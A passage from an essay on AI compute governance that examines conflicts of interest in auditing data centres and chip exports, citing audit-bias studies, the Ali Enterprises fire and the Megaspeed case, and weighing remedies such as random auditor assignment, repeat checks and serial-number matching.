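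In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found a similar pattern in nearly 17,000 audits of labour conditions at factories making clothing and other consumer goods in 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when its customer did. They also reported fewer if the same person had been to the factory before, or if the team had less training or experience. The auditors weren't assigned at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may simply have better conditions. The finding on repeat visits is harder to explain away, although some factories will have fixed the problems found on the first visit.

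Adding more auditors doesn't solve this if the company can still choose among them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Stations passed more cars when they had more competitors nearby, presumably because a driver whose car failed could go to another one.

### A certificate three weeks old

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA's own staff had not visited the factory, and a local firm had inspected it on RINA's behalf. RINA denied responsibility.

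A Pakistani court convicted two men in 2020 of starting the fire as part of an extortion attempt, so the certifier could not have predicted it. But a fire safety auditor is supposed to make sure that people can leave a burning building, however the fire starts. Window bars are also far easier to see than a fake chip, and nobody needed to disguise them.

The certificate had passed through as many companies as the computing in Abilene. The factory dealt with RINA, RINA dealt with the local firm, and a foreign customer saw only RINA's name. A certificate for a data centre should therefore identify the people who went there, the company that employs them, the date and the rooms they entered. Including these details costs nothing, and it would have shown a buyer in Germany that RINA itself had never been to Karachi.

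### Supplier, chip maker, paid auditor or government

All four have something the others lack. They also have different reasons to overlook a problem.

| Inspector | Advantage | Reason to overlook a problem | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server supplier | Delivery records, and can withhold the next order | Wants the next order | Its own staff may be involved |
| Chip maker | Serial numbers and keys of every chip | Sells more if it finds nothing | Often sells through server makers and may not know the final user |
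| Auditor whom the site pays | Skills and staff | Wants to return next year | Sees only what the contract covers |
| Government | No sale to lose, can punish | Trade and diplomacy | Few inspectors, and needs consent abroad |

The Supermicro allegations are the strongest argument against leaving inspections to the supplier. One of the accused was a director of the company that employed the compliance staff, so even honest auditors would have been checking sales that a senior colleague had brought in. A regulator shouldn't count a supplier's checks as independent, but they are still worth having because the supplier can ask for them before it ships anything.

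A chip maker has the best data, but it also has a large customer to lose, and sometimes more at stake than that. After press reports in November 2026 of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang of Megaspeed, Nvidia opened an independent investigation into the national security concerns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client. Nothing published so far shows that the relationship affected Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed, but nobody outside Nvidia can rule it out. That is a problem for a statement supported only by the seller's word.

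Governments don't earn anything from the chips, but they have other interests, so a government inspector who finds a problem may have to wait until someone else decides it is convenient to act. Seventeen months passed between the American check in Singapore and the addition to the Entity List, and Senator Pete Ricketts said the Commerce Department still had to explain the delay. Democratic lawmakers are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the department's investigation. According to The Korea Times, Reuters reported in June that the United States was holding off on listing more than 100 other companies to avoid tension with Beijing.

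The host government may have different laws to enforce. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November that Singapore does not enforce America's export controls, though it does not want companies to use the country to get around them. Singapore lacks full information on where the chips ended up. It asked the United States for some, but "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. The two governments are now working on a mechanism that would let the United States do its own enforcement.

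Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food safety inspections in the United States and found that inspectors recorded fewer violations later in their working day. Government inspectors counting servers probably also miss more as the day goes on, so they should check the randomly chosen machines before the paperwork.

The four should share the job. In the most promising division, a public body chooses and pays the auditors, private auditors make most of the visits, and the chip maker supplies records and testing software but has no say in the result. Government staff would then repeat a sample of the visits. The supplier and the site's customers could keep doing their own checks and report what they find.

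Financial auditing offers a weaker version. Listed companies in the United States still choose and pay their auditors, but since the Enron scandal a public board, the PCAOB, has inspected the audit firms' work. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. The board deliberately picks risky audits, so the share for all audits is probably lower. Still, the figure suggests that auditors paid by the companies they audit often fall short even when they know their work may be inspected.

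### What the remedies cost

**Random assignment** removes an auditor's incentive to write a friendly report in order to be rehired. It needs a pool of qualified firms, and the assigned firm will know the building less well than one that comes every year. Somebody also has to set the fee, and if it's too low, auditors will skip slow work such as opening servers. A levy on chips could fund the audits. A $100,000 audit of a site with 10,000 chips comes to $10 per chip, which is trivial beside a chip price in the tens of thousands of dollars. For a room with 100 chips, even a $20,000 audit would come to $200 per chip, so large sites would have to subsidise small ones.

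Firms in the pool shouldn't sell consulting to the companies they might audit. This may be the hardest rule to meet, because the firms that understand AI data centres best probably already have the operators as clients.

**Repeat checks** give an auditor a reason to be truthful even when someone offers a favour. Suppose that a second team repeats a share $f$ of the audits and recognises a false report with probability $q$. If a lenient report is worth $G$ to the auditor and exposure would cost $W$ in lost assignments, honesty pays as long as

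$$f\,q\,W > G.$$

If an auditor has $1 million of future work at stake, repeating 20% of audits and recognising half of the false reports among them makes the expected loss from a false report $100,000. The auditor would turn down a favour worth $50,000 but might accept one worth $200,000. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the measures in Gujarat belong together. When the site chooses the auditor, $G$ includes the fees from every later year. Random assignment removes that part, so 20% more visits could be enough to deter false reports.

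The second team has to come soon after the first, because chips can be moved. If it arrives three months later and finds 500 fewer chips, the first auditor can say they were moved in between. A visit within a day or two avoids this dispute, as does a record of each chip's identity from the first visit.

**Running a test on randomly chosen machines** is the most direct defence against dummies, and it can be cheap. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and inspectors take 60 eight-chip servers out of service for an hour, the lost rent is $1,200. The cost rises sharply if those servers belong to one large training run, since pausing a 10,000-chip run for an hour costs $25,000. Inspectors can usually avoid this by choosing the machines straight away and staying with them, but waiting to test them until the run next saves its progress.

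**Matching serial numbers with the maker's records** would reveal chips that the company never bought or that belong to someone else. The maker would have to hand over sales data that it regards as confidential, preferably to the public body and not to an auditor who might work for a competitor next year. Some mismatches will be innocent. If 5% of 10,000 chips fail and are replaced each year, a year-old list will be wrong about 500 of them. The site should therefore keep repair records, and the inspector should check a sample with the company that did the repairs.

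These measures overlap less than they might seem to. An auditor chosen at random can still mistake a good replica for the real thing, and even a perfect test of the chips is useless if the operator can influence the auditor, for example by paying for dinners.

### What the law could require

Few AI laws are designed to send anyone into a data centre. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors and how they protect the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of unreleased models. It doesn't require them to list sites or subcontractors, and it gives assessors no right to enter a compute provider's building. An assessor hired by OpenAI could ask OpenAI about the Abilene site, but the law wouldn't require Crusoe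 to let the assessor in.

Export licences offer a more direct route, because the Commerce Department already decides who may receive advanced chips in Malaysia or Singapore and can attach conditions. The department could require the recipient to pay into a common fund, accept whichever auditor the fund assigns and let that auditor switch on any machine. Compliance would take a few hours a year for a company that has only real servers, while a company with a warehouse of replicas would have to refuse the licence or risk the auditor trying to switch one on.
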